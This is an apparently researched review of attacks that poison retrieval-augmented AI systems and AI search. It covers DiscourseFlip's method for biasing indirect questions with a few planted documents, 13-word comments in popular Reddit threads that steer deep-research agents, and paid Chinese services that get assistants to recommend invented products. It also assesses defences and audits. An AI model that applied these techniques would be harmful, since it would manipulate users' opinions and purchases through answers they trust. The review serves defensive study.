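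Accurate one-sided passages give both stages of TrustRAG less to detect. In Yang and colleagues' set, the typical similarity between an added passage and its nearest neighbour was 0.798, barely above the 0.772 for human-written documents, and none were near-duplicates. Zhou and colleagues tested false passages with varied logic and style, and these succeeded at most 9% of the time against TrustRAG. But those passages all supported a wrong answer that the generator's internal knowledge could contradict, whereas a true report of a refused refund doesn't conflict with that knowledge. On a contested question, honest passages also conflict with each other, so the second stage might discard some of them.

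*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also removes documents that lie too close to the centre of a group, but *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that malicious documents form a separate cluster.

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, take almost the opposite approach and trust passages that resemble many others. They link each pair of retrieved passages with a weight:

w = max(sim(d₁, d₂) − α · [sim(d₁, q) + sim(d₂, q)], 0)

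Here d₁ and d₂ are two passages, q is the question, and α sets the penalty for resembling the question. GRADA then ranks passages by how well connected they are, much like Google's original PageRank ranked web pages by their links.

Suppose α is 0.4 and an honest passage has a similarity of 0.6 to the question. A false passage that copies the question might have a similarity of 0.9 to the question but only 0.35 to the honest passage. The link between the two passages would have a weight of 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.9) = −0.25, so GRADA would remove it. An accurate but one-sided passage might have a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.75 to the honest passage. Its link to the honest passage would have a weight of 0.75 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.23, so GRADA would keep it.

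Zheng and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.82 among genuine documents but only 0.35 between poisoned and genuine ones. With GPT-3.5, the best version of their method, GRADA, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on one dataset from 56% to 3%. They added only one poisoned document per question. They acknowledge that GRADA weakens as that number rises and that it assumes poisoned documents are a minority. Gong and colleagues tested GRADA against opinion attacks. With GRADA, Topic-FlipRAG got a document into the top five for 25% of questions, down from 36%, but the average shift in the answers fell only from 16.7% to 15.2%.

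### When the evidence is lopsided

A quota of two for and two against gives both sides equal space on every question, including those where one side deserves more. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It often arises when journalists who sincerely want to show both sides do so for facts that anyone can check.

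Suppose someone asks whether a well-tested vaccine is safe. The top 20 passages all say it is or are neutral, and two misleading warnings rank 25th and 40th. Without a quota, neither warning would reach the generator. With the quota, the system would search the top 50 passages and give the warnings two of the five places, so the defence itself would bias the answer. The quota would also help an attacker, because two passages on the scarce side would be almost sure of a place without outranking anything in the top five.

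The experiment was unlikely to detect this problem because the original ProCon documents were almost evenly divided, with 738 for and 740 against, so a balanced quota roughly matched the collection. On the unaltered collection, the quota moved the score only from +0.043 to +0.033. The result might be very different where 95% of sound sources agree.

Yang and colleagues limit the method to contested questions with real evidence on both sides and no widely accepted answer. This answers the objection in principle, but the method gives operators no way to recognise such questions. Public controversy is an unreliable guide, since people also argue about some questions where the evidence is clear, such as vaccine safety. Yang and colleagues also note that they tested only English, one retriever, one source of questions and machine-written additions.

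A generator that receives two passages on each side can still say that one side has much better evidence, because the instruction asks for balance only if the question is genuinely contested. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models under pressure from scepticism about science. None gave a falsely balanced answer in response, and a Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often under that pressure. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the tests varied the sceptical pressure and not the balance of retrieved passages.

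An operator could also set the quota to match the mix of passages that existed before an attack, though none of these studies tested this. Wu and Saxena use that mix as their baseline for measuring bias. If a trusted earlier copy of the collection returned four passages for and one against, the quota would be four to one. This would stop an attacker from changing the proportions, but it would also preserve any slant in the earlier copy and hold back new evidence when the facts change.

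Another option is to reserve prompt space by source instead of stance. In *W-RAG*, Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026) give each of several company collections a share of the prompt according to how well it fits the task. If regulations receive 40% of a 5,000-token prompt, they fill 2,000 tokens no matter how many news articles match the request. The researchers designed this method for drafting business documents and didn't test it against attackers.

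Other methods take the reliability of sources into account. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in the ranking. *ReliabilityRAG* describes RA-RAG, which estimates how reliable each source is and weights its vote by that estimate. Either could keep fringe medical claims from getting equal space, but they would work less well against an attacker who edits a trusted page. A source's reliability also doesn't settle how much space its side should get on compulsory refunds, where people disagree about fairness as well as facts.

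## Shifting opinion through questions that do not name the topic

An operator can apply a stance quota only to questions it recognises as contested. "Is there an AI stock bubble?" is easy to recognise, but a question about Microsoft's share price looks like an ordinary request for financial information. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this difference. To persuade people that there is an AI stock bubble, the attacker biases answers about Microsoft stock, returns on investment or the dot-com crash rather than answers to the direct question. Someone who reads several of these answers may conclude that AI stocks are overpriced without asking about a bubble.

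Topic-FlipRAG also biases many answers at once, but its questions are all about one named topic. DiscourseFlip covers a wider network, with an average of 146 questions around each topic.

### Spending a small budget

The attacker can plant only a few documents and wants to move as many answers as possible. Computer scientists call this kind of problem maximum coverage:

maximise |C(d₁) ∪ C(d₂) ∪ … ∪ C(d_M)|

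Here M is the number of documents the attacker can plant, and C(d) is the set of questions whose answers document d would shift. ∪ merges the sets, so a question counts once even if several documents cover it. The vertical bars give the number of questions in the merged set.

Suppose the attacker cares about five questions, can plant two documents and has three drafts:

| Draft | Questions whose answers it would move |
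|---|---|
| A | Microsoft stock, returns on investment, the dot-com crash |
| B | Returns on investment, the dot-com crash, data-centre construction |
| C | Data-centre construction, chipmakers' profits |

A and B each cover three questions but share two, so together they cover only four. A and C together cover all five, although C covers fewer questions than B.

With hundreds of questions, finding the best combination can take too long. A common shortcut is to keep adding whichever draft covers the most new questions. This always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, but it can miss the best combination. If the attacker starts with B, either remaining draft adds only one question, and the total stops at four.

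Overlap between documents is less wasteful in practice than in this example. In the formula, one document is enough to shift the answer to a question, but Yang and colleagues found that answers shifted further as they added more one-sided passages. A second document on the same question may therefore shift an answer that the first could not.

### Mapping the questions

DiscourseFlip first builds a map of subtopics within the main topic. A language model proposes the subtopics, and software discards those that don't match a Wikipedia entry. The software then links pairs that lie close together for a retriever, so one document could rank well for both. It also links subtopics connected by a line of argument, such as one development causing another. PageRank, which GRADA applies to passages, identifies the most central subtopics, and the software divides the map into small groups.

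A language model then writes a document for the most central group of questions not yet covered. A local model answers each question from that draft alone, and another model judges whether the answers take the intended side. The writing model revises the draft until the answers do, then tries to extend it to a neighbouring group. It keeps the extension only if the document still works for the central questions. Finally, it edits the wording to improve the document's ranking. These trials never involve the target system, so its operator wouldn't see them in the query logs.

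Both kinds of link helped the attack in a test on political topics. Without the retrieval links, poisoned documents reached the top five for 24% of questions instead of 33%, and the average shift in the answers fell from 30% to 19%. Without the argument links, the documents ranked as well as before, but the shift fell to 24%. Without the final ranking edits, they reached the top five for only 16% of questions. These figures are useful mainly for comparison with each other, because the main results give an average shift of only 19% for the full attack on political topics, with the same retrieval rate.

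### What ten documents achieved

Gong and colleagues chose 40 main topics from ProCon and from Wikipedia's list of its most frequently revised pages. The topics covered politics, sport, entertainment and society, with 5,843 questions in total. For each question, they took the top 100 passages from a web search, collecting 679,402 passages overall. Each attack could add ten documents per topic, or about one for every 1,700 passages already in the collection.

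The table shows how often at least one poisoned document reached the top five, and how often the answer moved towards the attacker's side. Each pair gives the result for attacks that supported the topic, then for attacks that opposed it.

| Retriever | Reached the top five | Answer moved, Llama-3.1-8B | Answer moved, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 44% / 39% | 27% / 33% | 27% / 30% |
| DPR | 23% / 21% | 14% / 17% | 15% / 18% |
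| Qwen3-Embedding | 16% / 13% | 12% / 14% | 14% / 14% |

The choice of retriever mattered much more than the choice of generator. When Qwen3-Embedding replaced BGE, the share of answers that shifted fell by about half or more.

Some of that movement probably had nothing to do with the attack. With Qwen3-Embedding, the documents from PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG reached the top five for only about 1% of questions, yet 4% to 6% of answers counted as moved. The researchers didn't subtract this background rate, though they had set the generators to give nearly repeatable answers. If the same rate applies to DiscourseFlip, the attack itself moved roughly 8% of answers with Qwen3-Embedding.

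The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The prompt instructed the generator to treat the retrieved text as absolute truth, even where it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. The paper's references cite versions of both generators modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. A larger, unmodified model with a more cautious prompt might be harder to bias.

The next table compares the attacks using BGE and Llama-3.1-8B. It includes *UniC-RAG* (2025), an earlier attack that optimises a few texts to change the answers to many diverse questions. The average shift measures how far the answers' opinion scores moved towards the attacker's side.

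| Attack | Answer moved, support / oppose | Average shift, support / oppose |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 9% / 15% | 3% / 8% |
| UniC-RAG | 11% / 10% | 7% / 5% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 13% / 20% | 5% / 11% |
| DiscourseFlip | 27% / 33% | 17% / 26% |

DiscourseFlip's lead over Topic-FlipRAG is smaller here than in the paper's main results, where Topic-FlipRAG moved only 9% and 13% of answers. The higher Topic-FlipRAG figures above come from a breakdown by subject and match the paper's separate efficiency score.

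The comparison gave every attack the same number of documents but tested the older attacks under conditions they were not designed for. PoisonedRAG targets one question at a time, but here it added the main topic's question to all ten documents. Topic-FlipRAG works on sets of similar questions, but the researchers divided the network into ten random sets. Grouping similar questions would have been fairer. UniC-RAG normally has full access to the retriever, but here it had to use a substitute.

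Results also varied by subject. When the attacker opposed the topic, 47% of answers about sport shifted, compared with 28% of those about politics. The sports collection had about 7,900 passages per topic and the political one about 28,600, so the attacker's ten documents competed with fewer passages in sport. Gong and colleagues suggest that sports questions are also more closely related to one another.

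On political topics, the average shift in opinion rose from 14% with five poisoned documents to 25% with 15, but only to 29% with 20. When the generator received more passages, poisoned documents reached it more often, but the average shift peaked at 20% with seven passages and fell to 18% with nine, probably because the extra ordinary passages diluted the attacker's message.

### How cheap the attack is

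Gong and colleagues report that DiscourseFlip needs 6.8 documents per 100 questions (ten documents for about 146 questions), compared with 23.8 for Topic-FlipRAG and 500 for PoisonedRAG.

The comparison controls only for the number of targeted questions, not for how many answers move, how long the documents are or how much the questions differ. With BGE and Llama-3.1-8B, DiscourseFlip moved 40 to 48 answers per topic, so it used 21 to 25 documents for every 100 answers it moved. This is still far fewer than PoisonedRAG needs, but PoisonedRAG succeeds on most of the questions it targets, whereas DiscourseFlip covers a wide range of questions and fails on many of them.

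The paper also reports an efficiency score:

efficiency = max(0, 1 − e^(1 − r))

Here r is the number of answers moved per document. If ten documents move 40 answers, r is 4 and the score is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The score approaches 100% quickly, so it can look almost perfect when nearly three quarters of the answers haven't moved.

### What users believed and noticed

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on 81 college students in three groups. The published percentages are consistent with 27 students per group. The main topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James.

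One group of students used a question-answering service with unaltered documents, and another used the same service after the attack. Both groups rated their opinion of each topic on a seven-point scale before and after four rounds of questions and answers. In the Topic-FlipRAG experiment, Gong and colleagues had collected ratings only after the questions and answers.

Opinions stayed largely stable in the group with unaltered documents. In the attacked group, 14 of 27 participants (51.85%) moved towards the attacker's side. The average shift was 23% of the scale for Biden and 24% for James, or about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. If this average covers only the participants who moved that way, the shift for the whole group was smaller.

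The third group used the attacked service but had a different task. Its members judged whether the answers showed signs of deliberate manipulation and, if so, what the manipulation was about.

| Judgement | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Named the attacker's real target | 6 | 2 |
| Suspected manipulation about something else | 14 | 11 |
| Thought the answers were normal | 7 | 14 |

In 85% of judgements across both topics, people either found nothing wrong or named the wrong target. The researchers conclude that the attack is well camouflaged. However, it hid its purpose much better than it hid the manipulation itself. People suspected some kind of manipulation in 33 of 54 judgements, including 20 of 27 for Biden.

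No group judged the unaltered service in the same way, so the study can't show how many people would have suspected it too. If half of people would have, the suspicions about the attacked service would mean little. Asking the question also made participants more alert, so ordinary users would probably notice less.

The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share who moved towards the attacker's side is wide, from about 34% to 69%. As in the Topic-FlipRAG experiment, the participants were students who gave their final rating straight away, so it is unknown whether any effect lasts. Both topics are also famous people, and many participants would already have had opinions about them. Some may have asked about Biden or James directly, in which case their change of opinion wouldn't have come only from indirect questions.

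### Defences tested

Gong and colleagues tried six defences, including four that other researchers had used against earlier attacks:

- **Rewording the question** before the search lowered the average shift from 19% to 15%.
- **Hiding random words** in each document had little effect on DiscourseFlip, although it weakened the older attacks considerably. DiscourseFlip relies on the meaning of whole passages more than on a few chosen words.
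- **Perplexity filtering** couldn't separate DiscourseFlip's documents from ordinary ones. It worked better against UniC-RAG, whose documents contain injected instructions and unnatural strings.
- **GRADA** lowered the average shift from 43% to 31%. DiscourseFlip's documents resemble ordinary writing on the subject, so GRADA has less reason to push them down.
- **Neutral rewriting** uses a language model to tone down every retrieved passage while keeping its facts. It stopped UniC-RAG almost completely by removing the injected instructions, but had only a limited effect on the other attacks because their arguments survived.
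- **A topic safeguard** tells the generator to stay neutral about a protected topic. DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its coverage and 45% of its average shift.

The topic safeguard cut the average shift by more than half, while rewording and GRADA each cut it by about a quarter. This ranking is approximate because the tests used different starting levels. The safeguard still seems worth having, although a large shift remains.

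None of the six defences controls how many of the retrieved passages favour each side. A stance quota would, and it could work without a list of protected topics if the system applied it to every question. But its classifier would need a definition of "for" and "against" for a question about Microsoft's share price. The classifier might label a passage on poor returns from AI spending as neutral because the passage never mentions Microsoft.

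### Why a list of sensitive topics misses it

A topic safeguard works only when the system connects a question to the protected topic. An instruction to be neutral about an AI stock bubble clearly applies when someone asks whether one exists. It has much less effect on "Was the dot-com crash predictable?", even if the answer dwells on similarities with AI companies. The test may understate this gap because the researchers let their question writer mention the main topic lightly where a question needed context, which would have made some questions easier to connect to the protected topic.

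Some existing protections are organised by topic. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes banners that direct people to voting information when they ask about registration, polling places or election dates. Anthropic tests for election-related misuse with 600 prompts. It also includes instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, so it doesn't need to match questions to a list. These instructions could still have little effect on a question that doesn't look political.

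Refusals can also cluster around well-known names. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that, in one system it tracked, content about Joe Biden drew the most refusals among political figures, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. An attacker who wanted to change opinions of Biden could avoid these refusals by targeting questions about related laws, events or colleagues.

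Google's AI-written search summaries show a similar pattern. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an audit of more than 17,000 results collected in Australia in 2025. Google most often withheld summaries for searches involving political figures or sensitive political topics. Searches about political issues produced fuller summaries, often without prominent links to sources beside the text. Google doesn't tell users why it withholds a summary, so this may not be a deliberate safeguard. If it is, it is incomplete, because someone who gets no summary about a politician could still get a detailed one about that politician's main policy.

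An operator could extend its list to related subjects, as Gong and colleagues recommend. But the 40 topics in their tests led to 5,843 questions, and many subjects belong to several networks. Microsoft, for example, could appear in networks about AI stocks, computer security and competition law. Telling the generator to be neutral whenever someone mentions Microsoft could also make it hedge about plain facts, such as whether the company's profits rose last year.

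### Auditing across related questions

Checking the stance of answers after each update could reveal this attack as well as Topic-FlipRAG, but the operator would have to check the whole network of related questions. Someone also has to decide which side each answer supports. For example, "Microsoft stock is overpriced" supports the idea of a bubble, while "AI spending has paid off" counts against it.

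A large set of questions can reveal many small shifts in the same direction. Suppose ordinary variation changes the score of a typical answer by about 0.5, and an attack moves the average score by 0.15. On one question, the attack would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Over 146 questions, ordinary variation in the average would shrink to about 0.5 / √146 = 0.04, so a shift of 0.15 would stand out.

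This calculation assumes that the answers vary independently, but related questions often retrieve the same documents, so the true uncertainty would be larger. Ning and Li estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together. An operator could adapt this by resampling groups of related questions. The operator would also need to record the direction of each change, because Ning and Li's measure shows only whether the answers differ.

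Control questions help rule out other causes of a shift in answers. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) compares document collections using ten questions about altered facts, ten about unchanged facts and five that combine several facts. If answers about unrelated subjects shift as much as those about AI stocks, a change in the model or the prompt is a likelier cause than planted documents. In the same study, some answers matched the reference even though the retrieved evidence contradicted them. An audit should therefore also examine the retrieved passages, where a problem may appear before the answers change.

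Software can look for documents that the retriever returns for unusually many questions. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) call these documents hubs and present a scanner for them in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*. In their tests, reviewing the most suspicious 0.2% of items found 90% of the planted hubs, and reviewing the most suspicious 0.4% found them all. They say that the retriever typically returns a planted hub for 20% to 50% of sample questions or more, compared with 2% to 5% for an ordinary document.

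DiscourseFlip's documents would probably look ordinary by that standard. With BGE, ten of them together reached the top five for about 40% of a topic's questions. If they rarely overlapped, each would appear for about 4% of the questions, or six out of 146. The attacker tries to avoid overlap, which also makes each document less conspicuous.

Scanning one subject at a time might work better than scanning the whole collection. In Habler and colleagues' tests, it found all the targeted hubs that the wider scan had missed. The DiscourseFlip tests used 146 questions and retrieved five passages for each, so at most 730 of the roughly 17,000 passages on a topic could appear, and one that appeared six times would stand out. A good general article on AI investment would stand out too, so someone would have to read the flagged documents.

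A shift across the whole network can also have an innocent cause. If AI stocks fell sharply, honest reporting would make answers about Microsoft, data centres and the dot-com crash more pessimistic at the same time. The operator would have to find out which new documents caused the shift, who published them and whether independent sources report the same events.

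## Planted content in public AI search

DiscourseFlip and the other attacks described so far were tested on document collections that researchers had assembled. Public AI search tools take their passages from the live web, where a planted page has to appear in search results, compete with the other results and stay online until a tool reads it. The tool's operator can't approve every source in advance, the way a company can with its own files. In 2026, several groups measured how well planted text works under some or all of these conditions.

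### A comment on a page that already ranks

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI agents that run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and two commercial ones (OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research). The questions fell into 11 groups, on topics such as dating apps, antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast subscription.

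User-written pages on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia made up 17% to 23% of what the open-source systems retrieved. In at least ten of the 11 groups, each of these systems retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. An attacker therefore only needs to add a sentence to a page that already ranks, and doesn't have to predict what people will ask or write a new page that ranks well.

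The researchers simulated this without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. If a chosen page was among them, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented business or product; otherwise, it left the results unchanged. The table shows what happened when they altered one page per topic.

| System | Altered page reached the agent | Report cited the page | Report named the invented item |
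|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% |

The invented item appeared in 22% to 37% of reports across all runs. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51%, which counts only the runs in which the agent received the altered page.

Two features of this test favoured the attacker. The researchers added the words directly to the extract, typically about 25 words, that a search engine shows under each result. A real attacker can't choose which words the search engine extracts. The researchers also picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, while an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. In a more demanding test, they put about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of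 reports still named the invented item.

The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. When the altered page reached the agent, an invented alternative to the roadside assistance company AAA appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. Many of these rates are based on about ten questions. For two groups of questions about dietary supplements, the altered page almost never reached the agents because few user-written pages came up repeatedly.

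Zhang and colleagues ran a later test after moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit said that people were already attempting such attacks. The test used a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached Co-STORM 99 times, and 46 reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* publicised the study in June and linked the finding to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers only examined which sources the two companies' agents cited. They didn't attack either one, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. User-written pages made up 12% of Gemini's citations but only three of OpenAI's 748, so Gemini may be much more exposed to planted text. The systems they did attack all used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer models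 may be less likely to repeat claims about an unknown brand.

### Why filtering at the source is hard

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, the average quality rating of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the rating mostly reflects how well the model writes, and barely reflects the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking may still be reasonable for medical or financial questions, but it wouldn't stop someone who plants text on a site outside the list.

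Perplexity filtering would have removed genuine snippets rather than planted ones, because the planted ones were slightly more predictable. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because an attacked report differed from the clean report on the same question by only a sentence or two.

A language model could also screen each user-written snippet, which would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%. The researchers calculated this increase but didn't test how many planted sentences the model would catch. The model would have to tell planted recommendations from honest ones, such as the restaurant recommendations people often post on Reddit.

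That leaves much of the work to moderators. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* that Reddit may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a person is behind them. This check could slow a large campaign but wouldn't stop one person from planting 13 words by hand. The researchers expect the burden on moderators to grow, because a few words in an ordinary comment are harder to spot than a long advertisement. They didn't measure how long planted comments would survive moderation.

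### Inventing something nobody has written about

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles on the live web. They first asked ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded which sites the tools cited. They then wrote articles on three harmless topics: an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion about technology. They posted each on nine publishing platforms, chosen because the tools often cited them and new users could post there.

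Each article contained markers, such as made-up phrases or figures that had appeared nowhere before. If a marker turned up in an answer, it had almost certainly come from the articles. The researchers queried all ten tools every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
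| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages cover only tools that cited the articles, from the day they first did so. Over the whole week and all ten tools, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four tools had cited the made-up concept and that other topics mostly had no effect. Both findings cover ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity, which mainly serve the English-language web. Of these, only Perplexity cited the opinion articles, and none cited the product articles. Four of the six Chinese tools also cited the concept.

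Planted text may work best where little else has been written. A search for an invented concept finds only the planted articles, while a search on a familiar debate finds thousands of others. This would explain the difference between the concept and the opinion topic. It explains the result for the invented product less well, because nobody had written about that either.

The questions may explain the difference. The researchers asked what the concept was, how people used it and how it compared with others, while their questions about the product were whether it suited a need, how it compared and whether to buy it. The product questions probably also retrieve reviews of real products, so the planted articles face competition even though the product's name is new. The result seems to depend on how much has been written that answers the question. Liu and colleagues caution that novelty, competition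 and the purpose of the questions all changed together, so they can't isolate one cause.

They also tested ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods, with only three posts each. For nine of the ten, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a marker. About a third of the 2,100 answers cited a post, and 29% repeated a marker. The weak result for the first product was therefore not typical of all concrete topics. Evidence about well-covered subjects remains limited, because all ten topics were invented and the study included only one opinion topic.

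In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström posted two fake research papers about an invented eye disease called bixonimania. According to ThePrint, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were describing the disease as real within weeks, and Perplexity gave a figure for how common it was. The papers contained obvious jokes, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that at least one stated that it was made up. The claims still spread, with no other pages on the disease to contradict them.

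The Cornell Tech results show that planted text can also work on crowded topics. Invented recommendations for brunch and dating apps did well, although both topics are widely covered. Sparse coverage helps someone who publishes a new page, because the page has less to outrank. Someone who adds to an existing page benefits from a busy topic, because a comment in a popular thread shares the thread's ranking.

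### Recommendations for sale in China

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed the sale of AI recommendations. It showed a paid service that made major AI assistants recommend a product that didn't exist. Sellers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation, the older business of raising pages in search results.

Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes how content is planted to influence AI assistants' answers. In the exposed case, a company entered details of an invented smart wristband into a generative engine optimization (GEO) system, which wrote promotional articles and published them online. Some assistants then recommended the wristband. More typically, a vendor asks the assistants about a client's type of product, publishes articles on news sites and self-publishing platforms, and asks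 again. If the brand now appears with the expected description, the vendor considers the job done.

Besides the wristband, vendors made up product reviews and doctors who supposedly worked at leading hospitals. A real but little-known liquor brand published articles on small websites that ranked it, without any basis, above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands, and several assistants put it in their top ten.

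Other content only slants the wording. An article may list real products with accurate features, but place the client first and name it again in the closing paragraph. Every sentence can be true, so such an article resembles the one-sided additions tested in the laboratory.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one such operation. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company. Starting from the accounts that posted them, they searched for other accounts promoting the same clients and kept those that showed signs of coordination, such as copied titles or posts about one client on the same day. They analysed 1,985 accounts with about 466,000 promotional articles on three Chinese platforms. On Bilibili, one of the three, the typical account had nine followers, so its articles were probably not written for human subscribers.

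The totals are estimates, since only the two purchased articles are certainly paid placements. A person who checked 72 accounts agreed with 92% of those the method had accepted, but the method had also accepted five of the seven accounts that the person considered ordinary.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, the kinds of buying questions that the articles target. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 7.2% when including copies on other sites and to 20% when including every page that names a client, though some of those pages are genuine coverage. Wenxin had the highest share, 18% by the strictest count. It took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

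Across 14 further clients, the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading competitor in 68%. This doesn't show that the articles worked, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without them. The assistants named some clients in nearly every answer and others, such as a cat food brand, in very few. How often they named a client had no clear relationship with the number of articles about it in the previous year.

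Liu and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by paying a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a fictitious scientific imaging method. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. This links a payment to an answer, but the test covered only one vendor and a topic with no competing pages.

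### After the broadcast

Being exposed in the broadcast changed how the network wrote its promotions, but the number of accounts publishing them each month didn't fall. On the main Bilibili accounts, titles promising a ranking fell from 50% of promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. A filter trained to recognise "top ten" articles would have missed more and more of the promotions. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordination between accounts, which persisted when the wording changed.

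They also recommend treating pages from one coordinated group as a single source. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warned Beijing Youth Daily of "synthetic consensus", in which many pages seem to agree but share one origin. A defence such as RobustRAG would count each copy as another vote.

Another response is to grade sources. According to Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association, DeepSeek gives the most weight to government sites, registered brand sites and national media, and treats self-publishing accounts without news credentials as high-risk. DeepSeek cited the smallest share of pages linked to the network and none of the articles on the three main topics that Liu and colleagues tested. Both results are consistent with source grading, though neither study tested it. DeepSeek still named the network's clients in 36% of answers. Grading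 may also push the trade towards better-rated sites. One vendor already buys space on news websites because it believes models give them more weight.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The number of articles matters in a separate dispute about the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. Some researchers suspect that its operators write mainly for AI systems, a tactic called LLM grooming. In October 2025, Wired reported that chatbots were pushing sanctioned Russian propaganda. Zhang and colleagues cite that report as evidence that people already manipulate AI search outside the laboratory.

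In a 2025 article that Tang and colleagues cite, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue that chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of information gaps, which they call data voids, rather than manipulation. If few reliable outlets have covered a claim, a search returns whatever has been published about it, whether or not the publisher meant to influence chatbots.

If publishing in bulk works by itself, chatbots should cite the network even on subjects that reliable outlets cover thoroughly. If the cause is a lack of reliable coverage, they should cite it mainly on obscure claims. The experiments with invented topics fit the second explanation, and so does the finding that Chinese clients with more articles weren't named more often. This evidence is indirect because neither study tested political propaganda.

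Gaps in coverage and manipulation can also occur together. Liu and colleagues deliberately wrote about things that nobody had covered, and a propagandist could do the same. The gap would then explain why the text reached the answer, but the publisher's intent would still be manipulative. If an operator removed the network's sites, someone else could fill the gap, whereas reliable reporting on the claim would give the search tool a better source.

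Counting citations can also overstate the influence of such pages, because a chatbot may cite a page while rejecting its claim. In the Chinese study, accounts in the network promoted a client, a bicycle brand, as the "king" of road bikes. Gemini repeated this, but Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion. An audit of the Pravda network would need to record whether each answer repeated the claim, disputed it or only linked to it.

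### Google's rule and the limits of promotion

Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. Google enforces them through automated systems and human reviewers, and can lower a site's ranking or remove it from search results.

These penalties are much better suited to a website built for spam than to 13 words planted in a long Reddit thread. Demoting the thread would also hide the honest comments, and the person who planted the text doesn't own the site. Google can ignore the comment in its own answers, but only if it recognises the comment as planted. The policy applies only to Google's search results, so a comment that Google ignores could still reach another company's assistant.

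A rule against manipulation also has to allow ordinary promotion. A shop that rewrites its refund page so that AI tools can read it more easily wants to influence their answers, but customers benefit if the page is accurate. *GEO-Flag* (2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting pages optimised for AI search, because systematic tools for this are lacking. The benchmark could help find such pages, but optimisation alone doesn't show that a page is misleading.

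Chinese sources offer two clearer tests. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that all that matters is whether the content is untrue, and that false praise counts as much as false criticism. Tang and colleagues instead follow China's Advertising Law, which requires advertising to be identifiable. By that standard, an unlabelled promotional article is covert advertising even if it is accurate. The table applies both tests to the shop.

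| What the shop does | Untrue? | Hidden advertising? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains its real refund rule on its own website | No | No |
| Pays for accurate praise in an article without an advertising label | No | Yes |
| Pays for a labelled advertisement with invented customers | Yes | No |
| Pays for invented reviews that look independent | Yes | Yes |

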